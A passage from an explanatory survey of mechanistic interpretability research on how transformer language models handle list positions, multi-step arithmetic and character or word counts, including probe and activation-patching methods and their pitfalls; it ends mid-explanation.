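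Another kind of explanation starts from the architecture. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculate how much each token influences the final one after many layers. If $A^{\ell}$ holds the average attention weights in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda_\ell$ is the share of the signal that comes from attention instead of the residual stream, they combine the layers as

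$$R^{\ell} = (1-\lambda_\ell)\,I + \lambda_\ell A^{\ell}, \qquad P = R^{L} \cdots R^{1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last row of $P$ gives the influence of every token on the final one.

An example with five tokens and two layers shows what the residual stream changes. Let every token attend evenly to itself and all earlier tokens:

| Share of signal from attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
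|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Early tokens gain influence because every later token can read them, directly or through other tokens. With attention alone, the first token eventually takes over completely as layers are added, as an earlier theory predicted. This doesn't happen in real models, where the residual stream preserves part of each token's own information, so the final token keeps much of its influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token takes over in the limit only if the attention shares $\lambda_\ell$ sum to infinity.

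In this example, the final token is the only late token that stands out. Token 4 gains a little from the residual stream but still has the least influence of the five. The tokens just before the final one would stand out too only if attention favoured nearby tokens, as it does in models that subtract a distance penalty from the attention score. The researchers tested models of this type. In BLOOM (176 billion parameters), the predicted ranking of token influence had a correlation of 0.91 with a gradient-based measurement. Without the residual stream, the correlation was −0.57. For MPT (7 billion parameters), the figures were 0.88 and −0.43.

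The theory gives a convincing reason for a general bias towards both ends, but it doesn't explain the results on lists very well. It has no comparable result for RoPE at realistic depths, and the models Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested use RoPE. It also describes influence by token position, while the padding experiments suggest that the number of items matters. And lexical and reflexive retrieval worked well in the middle, where both should have failed if the words there had too little influence. So the words were still accessible, even though their order was unclear. The older finding that models confuse binding IDs with similar vectors fits these results better.

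Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that training also matters. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to repeat the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while models that had to repeat only the last few items did better on the most recent ones. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy was highest at the two ends of the list. The architecture was the same in each case, so it can't be the only cause of these patterns.

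The architecture still seems to contribute to the advantage of early items. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, showed the same preference for the beginning, but T5, whose encoder can read in both directions, did not. Disrupting attention sinks in the trained transformers also removed the preference, and made them worse at repeating the whole list but not at recalling its end. In these tasks the model has to recall many items instead of one that matches a question, so the results are better evidence about access to parts of a list than about pointers.

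### What remains disputed about position

The belief experiments conflict less than it might seem with the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who challenge the view that models retrieve related words by position alone. The belief experiments used lists of two items, which have no middle, and position also worked well at both ends of the longer lists. Lexical and reflexive retrieval are also lookbacks, since each matches a pointer with an address, so the disagreement is about what the pointer contains.

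The lists of seven boxes are harder to interpret. About 30 percent of the position detectors and transmitters did not clearly carry position, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that position alone predicts the model's behaviour poorly in lists of this length. But neither earlier study used prompts that could separate all three mechanisms. In the three-way test, position gradually had less influence on answers about the middle of the list as lists grew from 3 to 20 groups, so in a list of seven it may well be the main mechanism in some models and matter much less in others.

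Model size could matter too. In the Qwen family, position had a stronger effect in larger models. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, a blurred position alone scored between 0.77 and 0.87 on two tasks, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for all three mechanisms. The largest model in the three-way test had 72 billion parameters, while the belief experiments went up to 405 billion. Running the three-way test on long lists in the 405-billion-parameter model would show whether its positional pointers stay precise in the middle of a list or only seemed precise because the stories were short.

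## Arithmetic: moving the operands to the final token

A pointer only helps if the answer is already in the prompt. The answer to "42 + 20 - 15 =" is 47, which the model has to compute before it can predict the next token. Because "20" can attend to "42", the model could compute 62 at "20" and move that number to the final token, where it would only have to subtract 15. Alternatively, attention could move all three numbers separately to the final token, where later layers would do the whole calculation. For short calculations, the evidence mostly favours the second possibility.

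### Separating the operands from the result

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied this in GPT-J with a form of activation patching that they call causal mediation analysis. They wrote pairs of questions with the same wording but different numbers, such as "How much is 25 plus 9?" and "How much is 14 plus 7?" They saved the output of every attention and MLP layer at every token of the first question, then inserted these outputs into the second question one at a time. If $r$ is the answer to the first question and $r'$ the answer to the second, the effect of an insertion is

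$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the insertion and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose that $r$ rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and $r'$ falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The two terms are 4 and 0.5, so the effect is 2.25, and most of it comes from $r$ having started near zero. Stolfo and colleagues also tried a measure based on log probabilities, which led to the same conclusions.

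The effects were large in the first MLP layer at each of the two operands (the numbers in the calculation), in the attention layers at the final token (mainly layers 11 to 18), and in the MLP layers at the final token around layer 20. The effects at the operands are unsurprising, since those tokens differ between the questions.

To find out what the other two places carry, the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. An MLP layer that writes the result should write much the same thing for both questions, so exchanging its output should have little effect on the answer. Exchanging the output of an attention layer that carries operands should still affect the answer, because it mixes numbers from the two questions, and the model might add 25 and 18.

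The results fit this prediction. When the answers were the same, the attention layers kept their effect, while the MLP layers around layer 20 lost most of theirs. At the final token, MLP layers in the upper half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2 percent of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed, but 4.4 percent when they were the same. The drop was similar in three other models. The share was also much smaller when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt (8.7 percent) or recall a fact (4.2 percent), so these layers seem to be involved in calculating, not just in producing numbers.

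Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that only a few attention heads in Llama-3-8B matter for calculations with two numbers, and that each copies information from a single operand or operator to the final token. A probe could recover the answer accurately only at the final token, from layer 16 onwards. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small transformers, where "=" attends to the operands in the second layer and the MLP that follows is critical for computing the sum.

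*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) looked for the operands by unembedding the final token's vector. The first operand was the top prediction after some attention layer in 49 percent of questions, and the second in 45 percent, but neither was ever among the top predictions after an MLP layer. In 64 percent of cases, one operand appeared without the other. The paper suggests that the model may need to attend to only one of them, but computing 42 + 20 requires both numbers, so the other operand more likely arrives in a form that unembedding doesn't reveal.

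Most of this evidence comes from calculations with two numbers, which have no intermediate result to store. Stolfo and colleagues also tested three-number calculations, but GPT-J was right less than 10 percent of the time, so they fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, to about 40 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning, its late MLP layers became more important, but the control was less clear. Those layers accounted for 24.7 percent of the measured effect when the compared prompts had different answers and 13.6 percent when they had the same answer.

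### Context-aware mean ablation

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied models that are much better at three-number calculations. Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, correctly answered 99.4 percent of sums of three numbers from 0 to 100. The researchers removed as much of the model's computation as they could while it still gave the right answers.

They first prevented the tokens from using one another's numbers in the early layers. Their method, context-aware mean ablation, replaces the vector at each token with an average over similar prompts that have the same token in the same place:

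$$\tilde{x}_t^{L} = \mathbb{E}_{p'}\big[\,x_t^{L}(p') \;\big|\; p'_t = p_t\,\big]$$

Here $x_t^{L}(p')$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after $L$ layers when the model processes prompt $p'$, and $p_t$ is the token at that position in the original prompt.

For the "20" in "42 + 20 - 15 =", the researchers would run prompts such as "7 + 20 - 15 =" and "88 + 20 - 15 =", then average the vectors at "20". Suppose one component of this vector held the sum so far, which is 62 in the original prompt. If the first number varies evenly from 0 to 100, its average is 50, so the component becomes 70 whatever the original first number was. A component that holds "20" doesn't change. The causal mask prevents the numbers after "20" from affecting this average.

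The operators and the rest of the wording stay the same in every prompt, so the averaged vectors can still encode that "20" is the second number in a calculation of this kind. This information proved essential. The researchers tried four alternatives to the averaged vectors, including using the raw embeddings and letting each token attend only to itself and the start token in the early layers, and the model got nothing right with any of them. Tokens therefore need to exchange information in the early layers, but not about the particular numbers.

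### Attention-based peeking

The averaging has to begin at the first layer. To control the later layers, Mamidanna and colleagues used attention-based peeking, which extends attention knockout to every token by listing the positions that each may read. If $K_t$ is the set of allowed positions for token $t$, the scores become

$$s_{tj} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } j \notin K_t$$

The experiments used two settings. In full peeking, a token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens, as usual. In self-peeking, it can attend only to itself and the start token.

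Blocking the start token as well made the model fail, probably because that token is an attention sink. If a head gives the start token 0.95 of its attention and the current token 0.05, leaving only the current token visible raises its weight to 1, and the head writes that token's value 20 times as strongly as before. Leaving the start token visible cannot leak any of the numbers, because the causal mask prevents the start token from attending to them.

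### Three stages in Llama-3-8B

The researchers first increased the number of averaged layers. Llama-3-8B continued to add three numbers almost perfectly with up to 15 averaged layers, then failed at 16. Next, they kept the 15 averaged layers and limited every token except the last to self-peeking in the rest of the model. This caused no loss of accuracy. Finally, they shortened the period in which the final token could read the others, and found that two layers were enough:

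| Layers | Tokens before the last | Final token |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | Averaged vectors | Averaged vector |
| 15–16 | Self-peeking | Attends to every token |
| 17–31 | Self-peeking | Self-peeking |

The paper's summary of this result gives 14 averaged layers, but the correct count is 15. The software numbers layers from zero, and the averaging covers layers 0 to 14.

Mamidanna and colleagues call the reduced model the All-for-One subgraph. In the "42 + 20 - 15 =" example, the token "20" never has access to "42", so the model cannot compute 62 at that token. The final token receives the numbers in layers 15 and 16, which leaves 15 more layers to finish the calculation.

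### How often the reduced model is right

The researchers measured the subgraph's faithfulness, which they define as the share of problems it solves among those that the full model solves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = P(\text{subgraph correct} \mid \text{full model correct})$$

Nikankin and colleagues use the same word for a measure based on the score of the right answer, so their figure of 0.96 isn't comparable with these:

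| Calculation | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
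| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The weakest result, 0.312 for A − B + C, comes from a calculation that the full Llama-3-8B model usually gets wrong. The researchers suspect the model has no consistent method for it. The subgraph works well in Llama-3.1-8B, which does have one. Multiplication is a more serious exception because the full models are fairly good at it, but the subgraph gets many products wrong that they get right.

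It is also odd that the subgraph does better with three numbers than with two. The prompt's format seems to matter here. For Llama-3-8B, faithfulness rose from 0.854 to 1.000 when the researchers replaced "A + B =" with "The sum of A and B is". But it fell to 0.005 on a word problem about two people's cookies and to 0.001 on a line of Python code, although the full model solved nearly all of these problems. In the Python prompt, the model also has to work out which number belongs to which variable, which may require it to move information earlier or through other tokens.

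The three stages were less distinct in two older models. Pythia-6.9B needed seven transfer layers and GPT-J needed eight, starting at layer 9 in both. Even then, faithfulness was between 0.44 and 0.79. GPT-J's transfer layers overlap with the attention layers that Stolfo and colleagues identified. The researchers didn't test models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into single digits and would require a different version of the method.

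### Does the full model work the same way?

The subgraph shows that Llama-3-8B can add three numbers without storing an intermediate result at an earlier token, but the full model may still store one. For example, it could compute 62 at "20", also bring the separate numbers to the final token, and be able to complete the sum using either.

Mamidanna and colleagues therefore also tested the full model. When they blocked the final token from reading the other tokens in layer 15 alone, accuracy fell sharply on all eight calculations. Doing the same in layer 16 reduced accuracy on all but two. They then removed heads from these two layers, starting with the least important. With 59 of the 64 heads removed, the model still added three numbers correctly 98.8 percent of the time. The five remaining heads were also the most important ones in the subgraph, and removing four of them reduced accuracy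 to 2 percent.

Three of the five heads attend mainly to one operand each: head 21 in layer 16 to the first, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. This is hard to explain if the model relies on a sum stored at the second number, because attending to the first would then be largely unnecessary.

One result suggests a difference between the full model and the subgraph. Blocking layer 13 hurt the full model's performance on A − B + C and A − B − C, but the subgraph transfers no numbers in that layer and still scores 0.995 on A − B − C. Layer 13 may carry information about the operators, which the averaged vectors would already include because every prompt used for the average has the same operators.

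A direct test would be to copy the vector at "20" after layer 14 from "50 + 20 - 15 =" into "42 + 20 - 15 =". The answer should move towards 55 if the final token uses a sum stored there, and stay at 47 if it uses only the "20".

### Two-step factual questions

Models do seem to store intermediate answers for some factual questions, such as John Lennon at "Imagine" in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Biran and colleagues looked for the intermediate and final answers by inserting vectors into an unrelated prompt that makes the model describe whatever the vector encodes. In Llama-3-8B, they could recover the intermediate answer at "Imagine" in 46 percent of the questions that the model answered correctly. The average layer at which each step first appeared was:

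| Step | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer appears at the earlier token | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information moves to the final token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer appears at the final token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

On average, the intermediate answer appeared before the transfer when the model was right and after it when the model was wrong. Each method detected a step in only some of the questions, so these averages don't all cover the same ones. They still fit the idea that wrong answers can result from moving information too soon.

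Mamidanna and colleagues describe their findings as contradicting this work. Both can be right, because the tasks may depend on different layers. Recalling a fact about a song uses early MLP layers, so the result is available in time to move to the final token. If the layers that add numbers come later, a sum computed at "20" would reach the final token late, and the model would still need more layers to subtract 15. Moving the numbers to the final token first would avoid this delay.

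Mamidanna and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that next-token training does little to make a model compute partial results at earlier tokens. But the models that store John Lennon at "Imagine" were trained the same way, so this can't be the whole explanation. The evidence from the factual questions is also weaker, since recovering a name from a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. Applying context-aware mean ablation to those questions would give a fairer comparison. Replacing the vector at "Imagine" with its average across contexts would remove the information from "the performer of", and the model should fail if it depends on John Lennon being stored there.

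### What happens to the numbers at the final token

The model may still compute the answer in steps at the final token. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2-3B on problems such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". In 63.6 percent of the problems the model solved, the intermediate result, here 9, became the top prediction at some point in layers 16 to 27, always after an MLP layer. But the paper doesn't separate the results by token. Also, because the operands range from 1 to 9, the intermediate result is sometimes a number already in the prompt.

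Nikankin and colleagues argue that the MLP layers combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics." One neuron in Llama-3-8B is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands or to particular last digits. Each rule helps only a little, but few numbers satisfy all the rules that apply to a given problem. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and the researchers matched 91 percent of these to a rule. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer less total support.

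Other researchers describe the same calculation in terms of periodic codes. A Fourier feature with period $T$ represents a number $n$ as a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With a period of 10, the angle gives the last digit. The number 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the angle for 4, the last digit of 14. With a period of 100, 14 and 24 have different angles, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. A period of 2 puts neighbouring numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so the periods work best together.

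Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) studies GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning on addition. In that model, MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly handle periodic parts, such as whether the answer is even or odd. If that also holds without fine-tuning, attention does part of the calculation as well as moving the operands.

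In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a single layer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months. When they copied the relevant part of the final token's vector into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the copied vector produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time, so its errors often come from the conversion. Consistent with this, the model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent of the time when the sum was higher.

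The addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP's total, perform most of it. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. The same neurons also help add months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire, the company behind the study, suggests in *a geometric calculator* that training encourages such reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters.

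These descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to even sums, for example, follows a simple rule and also has a period of 2. The remaining disagreement is over whether such neurons form an organised method or a loose collection. The groups in layer 18 look organised, but later layers contribute too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a neuron for the last digit of a sum in layer 21 and one for the tens digit in layer 28.

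Feucht and colleagues also found that the number of months reaches the final token at layer 15, while the starting month seems to arrive only in layer 18. In the All-for-One subgraph, the final token can't get information from other tokens after layer 16. If numbers in word problems also arrive as late as layer 18, they would not reach the final token in the subgraph, even though the full model still does the calculation there.

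## Counts and distances: decoding them and checking that they are used

In "42 + 20 - 15 =", every number has its own token, so attention only has to copy the numbers to the final token. But no token contains the number of characters since the last line break, so attention has to build that count from all the tokens on the line. The model may then have to use the count to compute another quantity, such as how much space is left.

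### How an attention head can count

An attention head averages the values it reads, so a line of four-letter words gives an average length of four whether the line has five words or ten. To recover the total, the head needs a reference token, just as an evenly attending head uses the start token to encode its position.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study that Anthropic first published in October 2025, describe a simple head that uses the last line break as its reference. Every token after the line break gets the same small weight $\alpha$, and the line break keeps the rest. The value at the line break is zero, and the value at every other token is proportional to its length. If $c_t$ is the number of characters in token $t$, the head writes

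$$\alpha \sum_t c_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and tokens of 4, 7 and 3 characters, the line break receives 0.85 of the attention and the head writes $0.05 \times 14 = 0.7$. Adding a 6-character token raises the output to 1. Because the attention weights must sum to one, the head can give weight $\alpha$ to at most $1/\alpha = 20$ tokens.

Without a reference token, an average can still show which of two words is more common. Suppose a head attends equally to each occurrence of either word, and the first word has a value of 1 and the second −1. Three of the first and two of the second give $(3-2)/5 = 0.2$, and the reverse gives −0.2. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found a few features in GPT-2 small that depend on relative counts in this way.

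### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from the earlier lines. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits on the current line.

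The count begins to form in the first layer, where five heads each contribute part of it. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, during which it writes a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. After that, it writes a default of about 40, adjusted up if the recent tokens are long and down if they are short.

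The five heads together predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. Attention heads affected the count about four times as much as MLP layers did.

To see how the model represents the count, the researchers averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance between these averages, which lie on a twisting curve. The researchers also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts. At "called", two were active, one that responds to counts of about 35 to 55 characters and another that responds to about 45 to 65.

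A curve can keep 150 counts well separated more easily than a straight line can. On a line, some of the vectors would have to be very long, and normalisation would then remove most of the difference in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths but point in different directions. Because so many directions have to fit into six dimensions, the similarity between two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts move apart, an effect the researchers call ringing.

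### Rotating the count to find the end of the line

At each line break, Haiku stores the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads called boundary heads compare this width with the current character count, using keys from the line breaks and a query from the current token. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths are only weakly similar, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices transform these vectors so that their cosine is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends most strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

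A circle can stand in for the six-dimensional curve to show how this works. Let an angle of $6n$ degrees represent $n$ characters, so a width of 50 is at 300 degrees. If a head rotates the count forward by 30 degrees, the equivalent of 5 characters, its score for count $i$ and width $k$ is proportional to

$$\cos\big(6^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big)$$

This peaks with 5 characters left, whatever the width. Another head could rotate the count by 90 degrees, or 15 characters. For a width of 50, the two heads give:

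| Characters so far | Characters left | Score with a shift of 5 | Score with a shift of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 45 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The head with a shift of 15 gives the same score with 25 characters left as with 5, but the other head gives different scores. In Haiku, one boundary head also produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, and the model resolves this ambiguity by combining about three heads with different shifts.

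Rotation requires at least two dimensions. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would keep growing along the line instead of peaking near the end.

A boundary head can attend to the same line break at every token and still convey how much space is left in the line, because the size of its output varies with that space. An attention sink whose weight varies with position can convey position in a similar way.

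The model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. About 90 percent of the way through the network, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Strings that mislead the heads

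Some of the heads that measure line width normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@". This string appears in git diffs, which record changes to code, and it can be a sensible place to start counting there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads divided their attention between "@@" and the line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line reliably. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when a prompt asked it directly to compare two lengths.

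The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Before the change, the line break had a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately, but a few, mostly from code, lowered it a lot. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to lower the probability more. This supports the account of the heads, although a string from code could also change the kind of text the model predicts next.

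### Counting down in Llama-3.1-70B

In a July 2026 follow-up, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write, for example, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to 10 words, nearly all the sentences had exactly the right length.

The researchers traced the target length by patching between prompts that asked for the same last word but different lengths. For example, the original prompt might ask for 12 words and the other for 8. They used only pairs for which the model's first seven words were the same. They stopped the 12-word sentence before its eighth word and inserted a vector from the 8-word prompt. If that vector carries the target length, the model should become more likely to end the sentence, and the logit for "telescope", the requested last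 word, should rise.

Patching the token after the number, "-word", had a strong effect from about layer 4, so attention had moved the length there by then. After layer 18, the effect almost disappeared because attention had already copied the relevant information from "-word" to later tokens.

Only three heads in layer 18 (24, 28 and 30) copied a noticeable amount from "-word" to the words of the new sentence. Head 28 was most active early in the sentence, head 24 in the middle, and head 30 right before the end. Their combined output grew steadily as the sentence approached its target length. The researchers identified these countdown heads by the size of their output, so the patching is more direct evidence for the role of the token and the layer than for the role of the individual heads. Switching off the three heads and checking whether the sentences run too long would be a useful further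 test.

The model can also infer a length that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts with two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters), each between backticks, followed by a third string. They then replaced the vectors at the two closing backticks with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model tended to end the third string near the shorter length, almost as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings. The closing backtick therefore stores the length of the string, as a line break in Haiku stores the width of the line.

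Stated and inferred lengths also have similar keys. For each length in one kind of prompt, the researchers found the length whose key was most similar in another kind. The matches lay close to a straight line ($r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97), and the slope of that line converts between units such as words and characters.

The geometry resembles that in Haiku. The keys form a curve ordered by target length, and the queries form a similar curve ordered by current position. In heads 24 and 30, a query best matches the key whose target length is about equal to the current position. Head 28 matches each position with a somewhat longer length, so it becomes active earlier. The query-key similarities show the same ringing.

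The researchers looked for other uses of the mechanism by searching ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. They found examples at the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that the mechanism has several uses but not how common each one is.

### Training a probe

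Much of this evidence depends on probes, which are easy to train but easy to misinterpret. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching and made little progress. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they hadn't expected the width to be present only at line breaks. The relevant features helped them identify which quantity to look for and at which token.

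To train a probe for a count:

1. Choose a token and a layer, and run the model on many prompts with different counts.
2. Save the residual stream vector $x$ and the true count $y$ for each prompt.
3. Find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum (y - w \cdot x - b)^2 + \lambda |w|^2$$

4. Test the probe on prompts that it has not seen.

The second term discourages large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred training examples perfectly by chance.

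A probe can have a high $R^2$ without giving the exact count. In Haiku, a probe of this kind reached an $R^2$ of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would be about 5 characters, while "aluminum" exceeds the line by only one character.

The high score also didn't show what shape the representation had. A probe with a single direction can work on a curve that twists but still moves forward overall, like a spiral staircase, but it fails on a circle, where two different counts can have the same position along any direction. A classifier with a separate direction for each count can work on both shapes. For example, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that in models that count objects in images, probes with a single output were unreliable, especially in later layers, but linear classifiers still worked.

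### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe's test examples should not share words with its training examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* trained probes to decode how often a letter occurs in a word and tested them on words that were not in the training set, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that "apple" has two p's.

Shuffling the true counts among the training examples is another useful control. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) used probes to study models that count animals in a passage. A probe trained on the real counts reached an $R^2$ of 0.99, while training on shuffled counts gave an average of −0.04, slightly worse than always predicting the mean.

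In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) ran a wider set of controls on seven models that had to count 3 to 15 words. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe at the answer position still recovered the correct count 85 to 96 percent of the time. With shuffled labels, the probe was right about 7 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common count would have been right 11 to 26 percent of the time.

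They also trained a probe to recover the number that the model actually gave. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe recovered it only 40 to 76 percent of the time, with the 76 percent coming from Llama 3.1-70B. Llama writes each of these numbers as one token, so the last-layer vector must contain everything that determines the answer. The probe's errors therefore show that a model can use information that a simple probe fails to recover.

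A probe may also work only within the range of its training data. When Ait Hou and colleagues left a single length between 11 and 14 out of training, the probe still recognised it more than 70 percent of the time. But when they trained the probe only on lengths from 3 to 10, it predicted about 10 for every longer list.

The hardest problem is often separating the count from the token index. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, trained probes on prompts with 3 to 15 copies of a word. Each extra copy made the prompt one token longer, so a probe could predict the count perfectly from the final token's index. In Llama-3.2-1B, $R^2$ rose from below zero before the first layer to above 0.99 after it, but the first layer is also where the causal mask would first supply an index.

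Varying the amount of text before the list, or mixing the repeated word with others, would separate the two. Ait Hou and colleagues' lists have a similar problem, because longer lists usually made the prompts longer. Garcia varied the length of the passage separately from the number of animals, which makes that result more convincing.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can accurately decode a stored count that has no effect on the answer. Suppose the model stores a count in two components of the residual stream, but later layers read only the first. A probe that reads only the second would be perfectly accurate, yet changing that component would not affect the answer.

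Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) may have found a similar case in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They placed short records in long passages and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many records there were. From the vector at the end of each record, a probe could predict how many records had occurred so far, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. But shifting the vector at the last record along the probe's direction didn't reliably raise or lower the answer. They tested only ten prompts per model, each with three records, using probes trained on prompts with ten records, so the shift might work under other conditions.

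The models use information from the records. Replacing the records with ordinary text caused counting errors, and restoring the original vectors at those tokens in the first layer removed about half of the added error. Restoring them after layer 23 in Qwen or layer 18 in Gemma removed less than 5 percent.

In the middle layers, heads at the final token attend to many records at once. Switching off 32 of these heads in Qwen changed the answer by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count, compared with 4 percent for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma, switching off six heads changed it by 24.7 percent, compared with 6 percent for random heads. These heads affect the answer, but they may use something other than the direction the probe found.

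### Three tests of whether the model uses a count

The first test deletes the subspace that seems to hold the count. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace, the new vector is

$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

In Haiku, deleting the character count subspace greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with deleting random subspaces of the same size. The small effect on other tokens matters because a subspace can also contain other information, and if the loss had risen on all tokens, the deletion might just have caused general damage.

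The second test replaces the count with another one. If $\mu_i$ is the average vector for count $i$, the experimenter can change the perceived count at "called" from 42 to $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

If $c$ is small enough, the model should predict "aluminum" instead of a line break. The researchers made this change in three early layers at both "also" and "called", setting the count at "also" six lower to keep the two tokens consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vectors was enough to control whether the model broke the line. Both tests also worked for the two-dimensional subspace that holds the number of characters left.

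The third test is activation patching limited to a subspace. It copies only that part of the vector from another prompt:

$$x' = x + UU^{\top}(x_{\text{other}} - x)$$

This keeps the rest of the original vector intact, but it can make a subspace appear to carry information when the model doesn't normally use it.

### When patching a subspace misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains the problem with a three-neuron network. The first neuron holds the input but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The third also holds the input and passes it to the output. If the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, an input of 3 gives neuron values of $(3, 0, 3)$ and an output of 3, and an input of 7 gives $(7, 0, 7)$ and an output of 7.

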